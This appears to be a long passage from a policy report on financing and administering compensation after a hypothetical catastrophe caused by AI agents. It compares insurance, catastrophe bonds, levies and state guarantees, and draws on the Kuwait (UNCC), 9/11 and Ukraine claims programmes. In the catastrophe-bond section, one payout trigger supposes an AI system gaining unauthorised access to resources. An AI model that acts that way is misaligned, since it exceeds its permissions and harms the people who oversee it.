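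Less is public about OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion (Field, 2026, *Anthropic has officially filed to go public*). SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed its shares in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion (吕, 2026, *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*). Google is in a different position because its parent company, Alphabet, made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from advertising. Alphabet could cover $50 billion with less than a year's profit. But Google also intended to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*).

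### Why market value is a poor guide

A company's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn, not money it could hand to victims. In the example case, customers would switch off the agents, regulators might ban them, and the share price would collapse just as claims arrived. Other developers' shares would probably fall too. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, warned investors about a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even if Anthropic's own models caused no harm.

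Developers have also promised much of their future income to suppliers. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing capacity. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, equal to 87 per cent of its run-rate revenue. EconoTimes reports that some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it does not use.

If the developer went bankrupt, its suppliers would usally rank equally with its victims for payment. Suppose the developer had $50 billion to distribute and victims claimed $200 billion. If suppliers also claimed $150 billion for broken contracts, victims would receive about 14 cents on the dollar instead of 25. Suppliers might also stop serving the company before it recovered. PitchBook (2026) points out that Anthropic buys computing capacity from a direct competitor, SpaceX's xAI division, under a contract that either side can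 end on 90 days' notice.

Victims could accept shares instead of cash. When the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville emerged from bankruptcy in 1988, a trust for its victims received a large part of its stock. If an AI developer worth $1.5 trillion lost 90 per cent of its value, half its shares would still be worth $75 billion on paper. But a trust could not sell that many shares quickly without depressing the price, and the victims' compensation would depend on the commercial success of the company that had harmed them.

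### Insurance

A law could require frontier developers to insure against harm to others, as many countries require drivers to do. The insurer would then owe the money even if the developer went bankrupt. But very little cover is available. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) puts OpenAI's cover at roughly $300 million, which is 0.15 per cent of the losses in the example case. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

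Ordinary insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Allen reports that more than 60 applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and that American state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a hospital in the example case could lose its cover merely because somebody alleged that an agent had caused the failure. Some insurers may never use their exclusions, and AIG told regulators that it had no plans to introduce its own, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Where exclusions do apply, hospitals and businesses that might have claimed on their own policies would have to turn to the compensation fund.

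Insurers are wary because one failure could produce thousands of claims at once. FDD (2025), an American research institute, uses cyberattacks to explain the problem. An insurer with customers in Ohio and Florida knows that a hurricane won't hit all of them, but spreading customers across regions and industries gives less protection against a digital failure. Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

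The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American reactors insurable by limiting what their operators could owe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the limit as the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as a precedent for AI and recommends strict but limited liability with compulsory insurance. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm its system causes even if it was not careless.

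A limit on liability is only reasonable if someone else pays for losses above it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes how the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty with mainly European members, has three layers of funding. Private insurance provides at least €700 million, the state where the reactor stands provides €500 million, and the member states together provide €300 million. The total of €1.5 billion would cover less than 1 per cent of the losses in the example case. The layers are a useful model, but an AI fund would need far more money in each.

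### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the cover that insurers will not. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly fee. If an AI catastrophe as defined in the bond occurred, the entity would release the money for compensation. Otherwise, the investors would get it back when the bond expired.

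To estimate the fee, Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year, then add four to six times that amount because the risk is new and uncertain. This brings the fee to 10 to 14 per cent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, those fees would support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

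At those prices, $50 billion of bonds would cost $5 billion to $7 billion a year. After ten years without a disaster, developers would have paid $50 billion to $70 billion and have no fund, although saving the same money would have built one of at least $50 billion. Bonds make the full amount available from the first day, whereas savings take years to build up. But finding buyers for $50 billion of AI bonds would be hard, because the whole catastrophe-bond market was only about $60 billion at the end of 2025. An AI disaster would also probably bring down technology shares, so investors could lose on both at once.

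The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a payout. Reti and Weil discuss three options:

- A court judgment would be accurate but slow.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above a set level, would allow quick payment. It might also miss a disaster that nobody had anticipated.
- A threshold for AI losses across the whole industry would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of careless ones.

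They suggest moving the money into escrow after a measurable event and releasing it once a court confirms liability. In the example case, the arbitrators who decide the common questions could replace the court, which would save years if the arbitrators met their deadlines.

### A levy before the event

Governments could instead require developers to pay a percentage of their revenue into a fund every year. The fund would need to collect an average of $5 billion a year to reach $50 billion in ten years. The table shows the rates this would require, before interest and running costs. The first two rows start from Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $81 billion, and the third assumes a larger group of developers with combined revenue of $200 billion.

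| Annual revenue subject to the levy | Rate to raise $50 billion | Rate to raise $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $81 billion, no growth | 6.2% | 24.7% |
| $81 billion, growing by 20% a year | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| $200 billion, no growth | 2.5% | 10% |

If the fund earned 4 per cent interest, the 6.2 per cent rate would fall to about 5.1 per cent. A levy of 2 to 6 per cent would be a noticeable cost for companies with thin profits, but they could probably pass some of it on to customers. Saving the full $200 billion looks unrealistic unless the industry grows enormously.

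In the example case, an extra $50 billion would double the total payment. It would more than triple the money available at the start, from $20 billion to $70 billion, or from 10 cents on the dollar to 35. These figures assume that paying the levy for years had not made the developer poorer.

The weakness of a fund that relies on growing revenue is that it collects most of its money late. At 2.4 per cent with 20 per cent annual growth, it would hold only about $4 billion after two years and $14 billion after five. The fund could borrow against future payments if disaster struck early, but lenders would want to know that the industry could still pay afterwards. A government guarantee of the loan would solve that problem.

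A full $50 billion levy fund could pay the $40 billion in claims for deaths and small individual losses in the example case as soon as the commission approved them. Iraq paid a similar total for its invasion of Kuwait, but the last of it arrived more than 30 years after the invasion. But companies would have to set aside billions for a disaster that might never happen. Governments could also be tempted to spend a large fund on something else, which is another reason to pay the levy to an independent trustee.

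### Charging the industry afterwards

In the example case, the developer pays $3 billion a year from future revenue. For a company with sales of $81 billion, that is 3.7 per cent of sales. If sales fell by 90 per cent after the disaster, it would be 37 per cent, a larger share than Iraq ever paid. Once sanctions allowed them to buy Iraq's oil, buyers had little reason to care who had pumped it, but many of an AI company's customers would move to a competitor after a disaster.

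A charge on the whole industry would still apply after those customers moved to new suppliers. American nuclear operators already have such an arrangement. If the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance on one reactor, the owners of all the others must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. Together with the first layer of insurance, this provides more than $16 billion without anyone having to save it in advance.

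To cover the $150 billion gap over ten years, AI developers with combined annual revenue of $200 billion would have to pay 7.5 per cent of it each year. They would object to paying for a competitor's failure, as many German companies did when industry's forced-labour fund asked them to contribute. Their objection would be stronger if the rule requiring them to pay were introduced only after the disaster. Even with a rule already in place, the charge would raise little if governments responded to the disaster by suspending all the most capable models.

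### State guarantees

A government that can borrow cheaply could cover the gap faster than any other source. Allen recommends a federal backstop for the largest AI losses, modelled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under that law, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, the American government shares insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks. FDD proposed federal reinsurance for cyber risks for similar reasons.

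A backstop for insurers would do little for the victims in the example case. It would support only policies that insurers had agreed to sell, and many insurers are now excluding AI. It would also mainly benefit American policyholders, while the victims live in 60 countries. To help the victims, the developer's home state would have to guarantee the compensation fund rather than insurers. Its legislators might reasonably ask why their taxpayers should promise up to $150 billion, mostly to foreigners.

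The state could charge developers for the guarantee. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 per cent, which would make the fee $3 billion a year. Private investors would demand several times as much to bear the same risk. But the 2 per cent is a guess, and if the true risk were higher, taxpayers would be subsidising the industry without knowing it.

Tran objects more broadly that state backing lets companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses, and that countries might compete for AI companies by offering generous guarantees with weak rules. AI is a commercial product, so the case for public money is weaker than it was for pandemic vaccines. Tran finds the case stronger where a government has helped develop the systems or has used them. On that view, a state that used the agents to run its own hospitals should contribute more than one that only hosted the developer's headquarters.

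### What has become law

No government appears to have enacted a compensation fund for AI catastrophes. The federal backstop that Allen recommends was still a proposal in September 2026. The European Union considered but never adopted an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims. Tran favours combining strict liability, collective funds and risk-sharing between countries, but does not design a specific institution, because agreement between rival powers seems so unlikely.

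The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that legislators could adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for an event, or a series of events within twelve months, that caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
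- at least $1 billion of property damage

The example case would easily qualify under the bill, and victims would not have to prove that the model was defective. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could recover full compensation from the richest of them, even if the others were insolvent. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to shift their liability to customers.

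But the summary proposes neither a fund nor compulsory insurance. Strict liability would make it easier to establish that the developer owed $200 billion, but the developer could still pay only $50 billion. The main financial benefit would come before a disaster, if the threat of liability persuaded developers to buy more insurance or to prevent the disaster.

### Incentives and the companies a fund might miss

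A common fund could lead developers to take less care, but only if it reduced what they themselves had to pay. In the example case, the developer can lose no more than $50 billion, so it already has no financial reason to prevent the other $150 billion of losses. The law could preserve the developer's existing incentive by requiring it to pay all it could before the fund paid the rest.

The levy could also be higher for riskier companies. Reti and Weil suggest an independent index that would raise or lower each developer's bond payments according to audits of its safety practices. Insurers use similar methods. LawAI notes that car insurers reduce their losses through safety training and devices that monitor driving. But car insurers have decades of accident records, and AI Frontiers points out that no comparable data exist for AI. Until such data exist, the index would depend heavily on auditors'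 judgement, and developers would have reason to dispute their scores.

Small companies would struggle with a fixed insurance requirement much more than with a levy set as a percentage of revenue. Tran is particularly concerned about start-ups in poorer countries that build products on other companies' models. The Future of Life Institute would exempt such companies and apply its rules only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A levy could use the same threshold, or exempt each company's first $1 billion of revenue.

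Raising money from developers of open-weight models is harder, because they publish the numbers that make up the model and anyone can then copy and run it without paying them. Such a developer may have little revenue to tax, and it may no longer exist when the harm occurs. The Future of Life Institute's bill would keep developers liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable harm from models they had released, but victims could not collect from a company with no money. Many countries compensate victims of uninsured drivers from a pool financed by other motorists' premiums. An AI fund could similarly use a levy on other companies to cover harm from open-weight models, though those companies would then be subsidising competitors that gave their models away.

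Some developers would be in countries that refused to join. Tran notes that China and other nuclear powers stayed outside both main nuclear liability treaties, and that until the late 1980s even the two treaties' members had no common arrangement for accidents that crossed from one group to the other. The international oil-pollution funds avoid part of this problem by collecting money from companies that receive oil in member states, wherever the tanker comes from. The 60 countries could likewise charge cloud providers and large business customers a percentage of what they spend on running AI, including open-weight models. This would raise money from the use of foreign models even if the developer's home state did not consent.

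The fund would still have to decide whether to compensate people in countries that had not joined. Excluding them would give governments a reason to join, but would punish people whose governments were too poor or disorganised to do so. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international programme compensated people in poorer countries, including those in conflict zones, for serious vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. Donors financed it through a small charge on each dose.

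## Deciding who files: governments or individuals

The COVID-19 vaccine programme let injured people apply directly. Every claimant at the UNCC, except a few companies, had to file through a government or an international organization. That rule came from an older practice called diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up its national's claim against another state.

Under diplomatic protection, the state presents the claim as its own. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held in 1924 that a state doing so "is in reality asserting its own rights". The injured person therefore has little control over the claim. Her government can refuse to take it up, settle it for a small sum or drop it to please an ally, and traditional law does not oblige the government to hand over what it collects. Before her government can bring the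 claim, she must normally have tried the courts of the country that harmed her. A stateless person usually has no government that can bring a claim for her.

The UNCC kept governments as intermediaries, but claimants did not have to sue in Baghdad first, and governments could file for residents as well as nationals. Each award belonged to a particular claimant, and the government received a confidential list of how much each claimant should get. But a government could still choose not to file.

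Three UN bodies could file for people no government represented: the UN Development Programme, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and UNRWA, which serves Palestinian refugees. The awards Gaffey lists for their 14 offices add up to $53.7 million, about 0.1 per cent of the UNCC's total.

### One claim from form to payment

Suppose a Sri Lankan housekeeper fled Kuwait in August 1990 and claimed the fixed sum for having to leave. Under the rules that Gaffey describes, her claim would have gone through these stages:

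1. Sri Lanka's government gave her a form, on which she affirmed that she had not filed another claim for similar losses.
2. The government filed her form in Geneva with those of other Sri Lankans. It affirmed that, as far as it knew, they were its nationals or residents, and that it had no reason to think their information was wrong.
3. If the UNCC's secretariat had questions, it asked Sri Lanka's mission in Geneva. The housekeeper never dealt with the commission herself.
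4. Once the Governing Council had approved her award and money was available, the UNCC paid the government. The government could keep its fee of up to 1.5 per cent, or $37.50 of a $2,500 payment.
5. The government had six months to pay her and three more to report the payment.
6. If it had not paid her within twelve months, for example because it could not find her, it had to return the money. The UNCC would hold it for her until 30 September 2006, when her right to it ended.

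The Governing Council could suspend payments to governments that failed to report or to return money on time. Every submitting entity eventually met its reporting obligations. About $50.2 million, or 0.1 per cent of the awards, was no longer payable by the end, mainly because nobody had found the claimants in time, according to the UN Compensation Commission.

Those are good results, but they rely heavily on what governments reported about themselves. The Governing Council did not require audit certificates until September 2003, three years after the UNCC had finished paying the regular claims in categories A and C. By then, most of the money for ordinary people had already passed through governments.

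### Egypt's claim for its workers

Before the invasion, Egyptians working in Iraq paid dinars into Iraqi banks, which sent dollars to their families under agreements between the two countries. The transfers then stopped. In December 1993 Egypt filed a single claim on behalf of 915,527 workers for about 1.24 million transfers worth $491 million. The average transfer was just under $400, too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

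The UN Compensation Commission's *Final Report and Recommendations of the Panel of Commissioners* (1997) explains how the panel handled Egypt's transfer claims. Under a memorandum with Egypt, the panel decided which transfers qualified before asking for the documents. Resolution 687 excluded debts that Iraq had incurred before 2 August 1990, and a transfer normally took about a month, so the panel accepted only deposits made from 2 July onwards. This cutoff excluded about four-fifths of the money claimed.

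For the rest, the panel accepted a copy of the Iraqi bank's payment order as proof. Egypt produced orders for $84.8 million and, after a reminder, sent the claimants' names on 42 computer diskettes. Iraq compared the claims with its own records and objected to 31,708 of them, mostly on a legal ground that the panel had already rejected. The panel found that 785 claims had no payment order and that Egypt had overstated the amounts for 142 claimants. These errors came to about $358,000, or 0.4 per cent of the total. In October 1997 the Governing Council approved $84.4 million for 223,817 claims.

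Egypt's lists were very accurate but may not have been complete. Egypt argued that some payment orders had disappeared in the wartime post. One bank in Cairo should have received orders worth as much as the Bank of Alexandria's, but those that reached it were worth less than half that. Iraq had earlier put the orders issued after 2 August at $118 million, and did not respond when Egypt asked how it had calculated that figure. The panel accepted that the true total might well be more than $84.8 million, but would not make awards to people whose names and amounts it did not have.

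The workers had received yellow forms as receipts for their deposits, but Egypt did not submit even a sample of these as evidence that payment orders were missing. If workers could have sent in their own receipts, the panel might have been able to pay some of those whose orders never arrived.

### Palestinians whom governments turned away

Many Palestinians in Kuwait held Jordanian passports or Lebanese travel documents, so they depended on governments that did not always accept their claims. The normal filing period for individuals ended in January 1996. In December 2001 the Governing Council opened a programme for Palestinians who had lacked a "full and effective opportunity" to file, and the Palestinian Authority submitted their claims.

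The UN Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (2004) shows how the panel applied that test to people who had stayed in Kuwait after the war:

- Some had travelled to Jordan to file, but officials there refused their claims because Kuwaiti residence permits in their passports suggested that they did not live in Jordan. The panel accepted these people.
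- Some had heard about the refusals and did not make the journey. The panel rejected them because they could not prove that they had tried.
- Some had feared losing their right to live in Kuwait if they left. The panel rejected them too, because their permits allowed absences of up to six months.

The decision about people who did not make the journey was harsh. The panel's own search found that very few residents of Kuwait had filed through Jordan, so these people were probably right to expect a refusal. But the panel had reason to insist on proof, because seven unrelated claimants had supported their explanations with a copy of the same person's passport.

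The panel admitted 406 of the 965 claims in that group. It had earlier admitted 883 of 1,691 in another group, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the first instalment of Palestinian late claims* (2003). The successful claims in the two groups received an average of nearly $19,000, more than twelve years after the invasion. Awards on claims submitted by the Palestinian Authority eventually reached $153.2 million. This was nearly three times what the UN agencies, which had missed many of the people who most needed them, obtained for everyone they represented.

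Stateless residents of Kuwait, known as bedouns, also had to wait for a special programme, which the Governing Council set up in 2004. The Kuwaiti government then obtained $2,500 for each of 31,868 claims.

### Direct filing in Ukraine

Ukrainians file their own claims with the Register of Damage for Ukraine through Diia, a government website for public services that fills in part of the form from state databases. Claimants can add documents and photographs. Filing takes 10 to 20 minutes, according to the Register's *Rules and claim forms for twelve new claims categories adopted*.

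The claim goes directly to the Register in The Hague. According to *Claims Processing*, from the Register of Damage for Ukraine, staff check that the claimant is eligible and that the harm happened in Ukraine, on or after 24 February 2022, because of Russia's wrongful acts. A board then decides whether to record the claim, and the claimant gets the decision through Diia. Since 3 December 2026, according to the Ukrainian legal newspaper Zakon i Biznes (2026), claimants have also been able to follow a claim's progress, add evidence or withdraw it, whereas the Egyptian workers could not do any of these things.

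Direct filing still depends on the state, because Ukrainian ministries built the service and more than 20 million people already used the government's Diia platform. According to instructions from Chuguiv Gromada, a local authority in eastern Ukraine, claimants need an email address, a Ukrainian phone number and an electronic signature or bank login. Someone deported to Russia might have none of these. The Register's rules also provide for offline filing at public service centres.

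The Register had received only 210,000 claims by late November 2026, although the war has displaced millions of people. The Register opened its categories gradually and nobody has promised to pay, so the website may not be the main reason for the low number. Checking the claims is also slow. By the end of September, the Register had recorded only about a third of the claims it had received, by UNN's figures.

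Commission staff can also go out and collect claims. The UN Register of Damage (UNRoD) records damage caused by the wall that Israel built in the occupied Palestinian territory. Its *Rules and Regulations Governing the Registration of Claims* allow any person or company to submit a claim. UNRoD staff were still gathering forms locally in 2020, more than a decade after the register's first progress report. This method can reach people without internet access or a helpful government, but it is slow.

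### Money, fraud and unequal help

Governments differ in how much help they can give claimants. Indians received $472 million in category C, which covered losses such as wages and belongings, and $389 million for having to leave. Sri Lankans received $321 million for having to leave, but only $12 million in category C. Weak support from Sri Lanka's government might explain some of the gap. But many Sri Lankans were domestic workers with few possessions, and claimants could get a higher fixed sum for having to leave if they gave up other claims.

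Sending money through governments gives dishonest officials a chance to keep some of it. Paying directly into claimants' bank or mobile-money accounts makes that harder, though an official could still demand a share afterwards. Direct filing makes it easier for criminals to invent claimants, especially now that AI can quickly produce a convincing hospital letter. Governments can check names against their population registers, but they may not want to be strict, because when a fund cannot pay everyone in full, each false claim they let through brings their country money at other countries' expense.

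If people file for themselves, firms may offer to fill in the forms for a percentage of the award. United States law limits lawyers to 10 per cent of a VCF award, but even that would be too much for a simple online form. In the example case, a person with an average $3,000 claim would receive $750, so a firm charging 10 per cent could take $75 for perhaps 20 minutes' work. A commission could ban percentage fees on small claims and offer free help.

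The UNCC's way of paying governments would also work badly in the example case. A government would get at most $11.25, or 1.5 per cent, for handling that $750 payment, and it would have to pay its clerks long before the money arrived. It could keep $8,250 from the average business claim, at the 3 per cent the UNCC allowed for larger claims, though that claim might need less help. A flat fee of $20 for each small claim would cost at most $200 million, or 0.4 per cent of the $50 billion. The commission should pay this fee soon after filing, but only for claimants whose identity it has confirmed.

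### Who should file in the example case

| Type of claim | Who should file | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small individual losses | The person, online or at a local office | Claimants can add evidence and correct mistakes | Many people will need help |
| Deaths | The family, with the government confirming the death | The family knows who depended on the victim | Relatives may disagree about who should claim |
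| Businesses | The business | It has the accounts and may not want officials to see them | The commission gets no help with screening |
| Government losses | The government | It knows what it spent | It has an incentive to exaggerate |
| Identical losses in one set of records, such as a power company's customer list | The government, for everyone listed | Filing is cheap, as in the Egyptian case | The list may leave people out |
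| Losses recorded only in company logs | The commission, with the user's agreement | Users may not know what happened to them | The logs may be incomplete |

The strongest argument for having governments file small claims is that the UNCC received 2.69 million claims through governments in the 1990s, while Ukraine's digital register, where people file for themselves through the government app Diia, has received less than a tenth as many. Few countries have an app as widely used. Governments should run local filing offices and submit claims in bulk where good records exist. But the commission should always let people file directly, because a government that controls the only way to file can exclude them, as happened to many Palestinians.

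Suppose one of the 60 governments refuses to take part because it does not want to offend the developer's home state. An average country would have about 167,000 small individual claims, worth $500 million before any reduction. Under diplomatic protection, these claimants would probably get nothing. They could file directly if the rules allowed it, but their government could block the website or threaten anyone who used it. UN agencies and local charities could help. They would need money and staff in advance, because the UN offices at the UNCC handled far smaller sums. The government should lose its own claim if it misses the deadline, but its residents should be able to file later.

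Refugees should be able to file wherever they are, regardless of their nationality or residence permit. If an office turns someone away, it should have to give written reasons and send the details to the commission. The claimant would then have proof of being turned away, which many Palestinians lacked.

Some users would not know they had a claim. An AI agent might have cancelled someone's medical appointment or sent a payment to the wrong account, and the only record might be in the logs of the developer, hospital or bank. The commission should have the power to demand those logs, use them to prepare claims and ask users to confirm the details. The filing period should start only when the user receives this request.

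Logs often identify an account without showing who was using it, so users should be able to submit evidence that the logs lack, such as bank statements or screenshots, much as the Egyptian workers could have used their yellow forms. The commission should also keep log-based claims away from users' governments unless the users agree, because the logs could reveal an illness or contact with a banned political group.

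## Deciding which losses count: causation and evidentiary presumptions

A properly filed claim can still fail if the respondent did not cause the loss. Resolution 687 made Iraq liable for "direct loss" but did not define the term, so the UNCC's Governing Council had to write rules for applying it to millions of claims.

### What counted as a direct loss

Under the UN Compensation Commission's *Criteria for additional Categories of Claims* (1992), a loss was direct if it resulted from any of the following:

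- military operations, or the threat of military action, by either side between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991
- leaving Iraq or Kuwait in that period, being unable to leave, or deciding not to return
- acts of Iraqi officials, employees or agents in connection with the invasion or occupation
- the breakdown of civil order in Kuwait or Iraq in that period
- hostage-taking or other illegal detention

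The words "by either side" made Iraq liable for damage its enemies did. In January 1991 Allied forces began attacking Iraq's communications network, including the civilian part. The UN Compensation Commission reported in 2001 that a panel still decided Iraq owed foreign telephone agencies for the revenue they lost on calls to Iraq. Iraq was also liable for looting by ordinary criminals, because its liability extended to losses from the breakdown of civil order. A state that starts a war should answer for the fighting and disorder that predictably follow.

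The panels did not apply this reasoning consistently. Some people with Jordanian passports said that Kuwaitis had arrested them in the last days of the war and sent them to camps in Saudi Arabia, where guards tortured some of them. According to the UN Compensation Commission's *Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners Concerning Individual Claims* (1994), the panel found these claims well substantiated but rejected them because Iraq had no control over the people or places involved. Losses from Allied bombing qualified, even though Iraq had no control over the bombers, because the Governing Council had put military operations on its list.

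Outside Iraq and Kuwait, a threat counted only if it was credible, serious and within the actual military capability of whoever made it (UN Compensation Commission, 1999). To determine how far the danger had reached, the panel had its staff research the range of Iraq's Scud missiles and the extent of its minefields. It then listed the places and dates that qualified. The parts of Saudi Arabia within missile range qualified for the whole period, but Israel qualified only from 15 January 1991. A loss in a listed place still had to be direct, and a claimant elsewhere could succeed with enough evidence.

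The panel also set an end date for the telephone claims. It allowed lost revenue until 2 August 1991, five months after the fighting ended, because Kuwait's network took about that long to recover. It refused to compensate one agency for expanding its network to serve workers who had come home from the Gulf, because the agency's own government had chosen to give them priority for new lines.

### Losses from the trade embargo

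The embargo began on 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion, so a company that lost its Iraqi customers that autumn could blame the invasion, the embargo or both. The UN Compensation Commission's *Compensation for Business Losses Resulting from Iraq's Unlawful Invasion and Occupation* (1993) set the rules below. The ship example comes from the Governing Council, and the other two are illustrations.

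| Cause of the loss | Example | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| The embargo alone | An exporter could have delivered safely, but sanctions forbade it | None |
| The invasion caused one part and the embargo another | Soldiers looted a firm's warehouse, and sanctions then stopped its exports | The warehouse loss only |
| The invasion and the embargo each explain the whole loss | A ship turned back from a port that was both unsafe and under embargo | In full |

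The rule for the ship deals with a weakness in the usual test of causation, under which an event causes a loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. The embargo and the danger at the port would each have stopped the ship on its own, so neither would qualify as a cause.

Refusing claims for losses that came from the embargo alone is harder to justify, because the embargo was as much a response to the invasion as the Allied bombing was. The Governing Council said only that the causal link was not direct enough. It had a better practical reason, which was that businesses almost anywhere could have claimed, because the embargo raised the world oil price for a time and deprived suppliers in many countries of their customers. For the same reason, claimants could not rely on the "chaotic economic situation" after the invasion and had to describe in detail how they had lost money.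 They also had to take reasonable steps to limit the loss, for example by reselling goods they could no longer deliver.

### How much proof each claimant needed

Article 35 of the UNCC's rules made claimants responsible for proving their claims, but asked for more evidence as the sums grew:

- In category A, claimants needed simple documents showing that they had left and when.
- In category B, they needed simple documents of the injury and its date, or of the death and the family relationship, and some evidence of a link to the invasion.
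- In category C, they needed the "reasonable minimum" of evidence for the circumstances and the amount. Wooldridge and Elias note that claims below about $20,000 ordinarily required less.
- In categories D, E and F, they needed documents and other evidence sufficient to show both the circumstances and the amount.

The panels enforced the standard for companies, reducing or refusing awards when a company sent only a claim form and a short statement, or an accountant's report without the records behind it. Two of the five telephone agencies received nothing for lost revenue because their records were missing or defective. Another panel excused companies for losing papers in looted offices in Kuwait, but expected them to produce any records their head offices abroad should have kept.

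This difference in treatment is reasonable. An error in a category A claim cost a few thousand dollars, while the average category E award was $7.1 million. A company also usually has accountants and copies of its records. The category B panel went further for people who said Iraqi forces had tortured them in detention. It accepted their claims without medical records if an official body confirmed the detention, partly because 76 of 100 former detainees in one study reported torture or other cruel treatment.

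### Three presumptions

The torture rule was an evidentiary presumption, which treats a fact as proved once the claimant has proved a simpler one. Two more UNCC presumptions and one from the VCF worked as follows.

| | Departure (category A) | Vehicles in Kuwait (category C) | Illness (VCF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant proves | Leaving Iraq or Kuwait between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991 | Owning the vehicle | Being near a crash site or a debris-removal route between 11 September 2001 and 30 May 2002, and having a listed illness |
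| What the programme presumes | The invasion caused the departure and a loss equal to the fixed sum | The owner lost the vehicle because of the invasion | Exposure at the site caused or worsened the illness |
| What could rebut the claim | Records of a departure outside those dates | Proof that the owner had sold the vehicle earlier or driven it out | Proof of absence, or an illness that began too soon |

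The UN Compensation Commission's *Letter Dated 3 November 1994 from the President of the Governing Council* (1994) describes how the departure rule worked for the first 53,845 awards. Computers confirmed more than 99 per cent of these awards by matching names against travel records from governments and aid organizations. Some claimants had misread the form and entered the date they first left home to work in the Gulf. The panel accepted their claims if the travel records showed a departure in the right period. Nobody asked why claimants had left, so in practice nothing could rebut the presumption about the cause.

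For vehicles, the UN Compensation Commission's *Letter Dated 6 June 1996 from the President of the Governing Council* (1996) calls the presumption rebuttable. Non-Kuwaitis established ownership by giving the make or model, the registration or identification number, and the original cost or value. The panel limited overpayment by awarding the lowest of the amount claimed, the original cost and a standard market price.

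The VCF relies on a federal medical programme, the World Trade Center Health Program, to certify illnesses. Claimants can prove they were present with an employer's letter, a lease or sworn witness statements. A doctor formally assesses the link between exposure and illness, but the programme will usually certify a listed cancer if the claimant had enough exposure and enough time passed before diagnosis. For most solid tumours the minimum is four years, so the programme would normally reject a colon cancer diagnosed in 2003.

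### When a presumption pays the wrong people

Presumptions are fair when the events that caused the harm also destroyed the proof. By the end of the occupation, Kuwait had about a fifth of its former health workers, and the hospitals still open were running at 10 to 20 per cent of capacity. Many injured people never saw a doctor, and many families waited months for a death certificate. If the UNCC had insisted on ordinary medical records, Iraq would have benefited from the damage its own army had done.

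Presumptions also make it easier to treat similar claimants equally. The category B panel found that the quality of evidence varied with claimants' education and income and with how much help their governments had given. A labourer and an engineer who fled on the same bus should not receive different decisions because the engineer completed the forms better.

The respondent may end up paying for losses that would have happened anyway. Some foreign workers would have left Kuwait during those seven months because their contracts were ending. If that was true of one in ten successful category A claimants, the UNCC overpaid by about $315 million, or 0.6 per cent of all its awards. Checking everyone's reasons for leaving would have saved money only if each check cost less than about $370, a tenth of the average award. That might have been possible, since the commission's total costs came to $158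 a claim. But the checks would have meant interviewing hundreds of thousands of people, and the nine in ten with valid claims would have waited longer for their money.

Cancer is a harder case because it is common. Suppose 1,000 people in a group would ordinarily develop a certain cancer, and exposure to dust raises the number to 1,100. Each patient has a 9 per cent chance of being one of the extra 100. A court that asks whether dust was more likely than not the cause would reject all 1,100, including the 100 real victims. Under a presumption, all 1,100 would be paid, although 1,000 would have become ill anyway. Paying everyone 9 per cent of their loss would get the total right but leave the real victims with very little. A government may reasonably choose to overpay rescue workers and their neighbours from public money, but the choice is harder when the money comes out of other victims'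 awards.

A commission can also limit a presumption to the circumstances in which it is most likely to be true. The category B panel presumed that any accident with an Iraqi military vehicle resulted from the invasion. For other road accidents, it presumed this only around the beginning and end of the occupation, when the disorder was worst. Between those periods, claimants needed clear evidence of a link to the invasion, because fatal road accidents also happen in peacetime.

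### A causation rule for the example case

The bench of arbitrators that decides the common questions could publish an official list of affected systems, places and dates. One entry might be the booking system of a named hospital from the fourth to the fifteenth day of the disruption. The commission would then apply these rules:

1. Claimants must show that they relied on a listed system at that place and time, and that they suffered a loss of the kind its failure would normally cause. The commission then presumes that the agents caused the loss.
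2. Specific evidence of another cause rebuts the presumption.
3. Anyone with a loss outside the list may still claim, but must prove the cause.
4. The dates for each system run until its operator could reasonably have restored it, as in the telephone claims.

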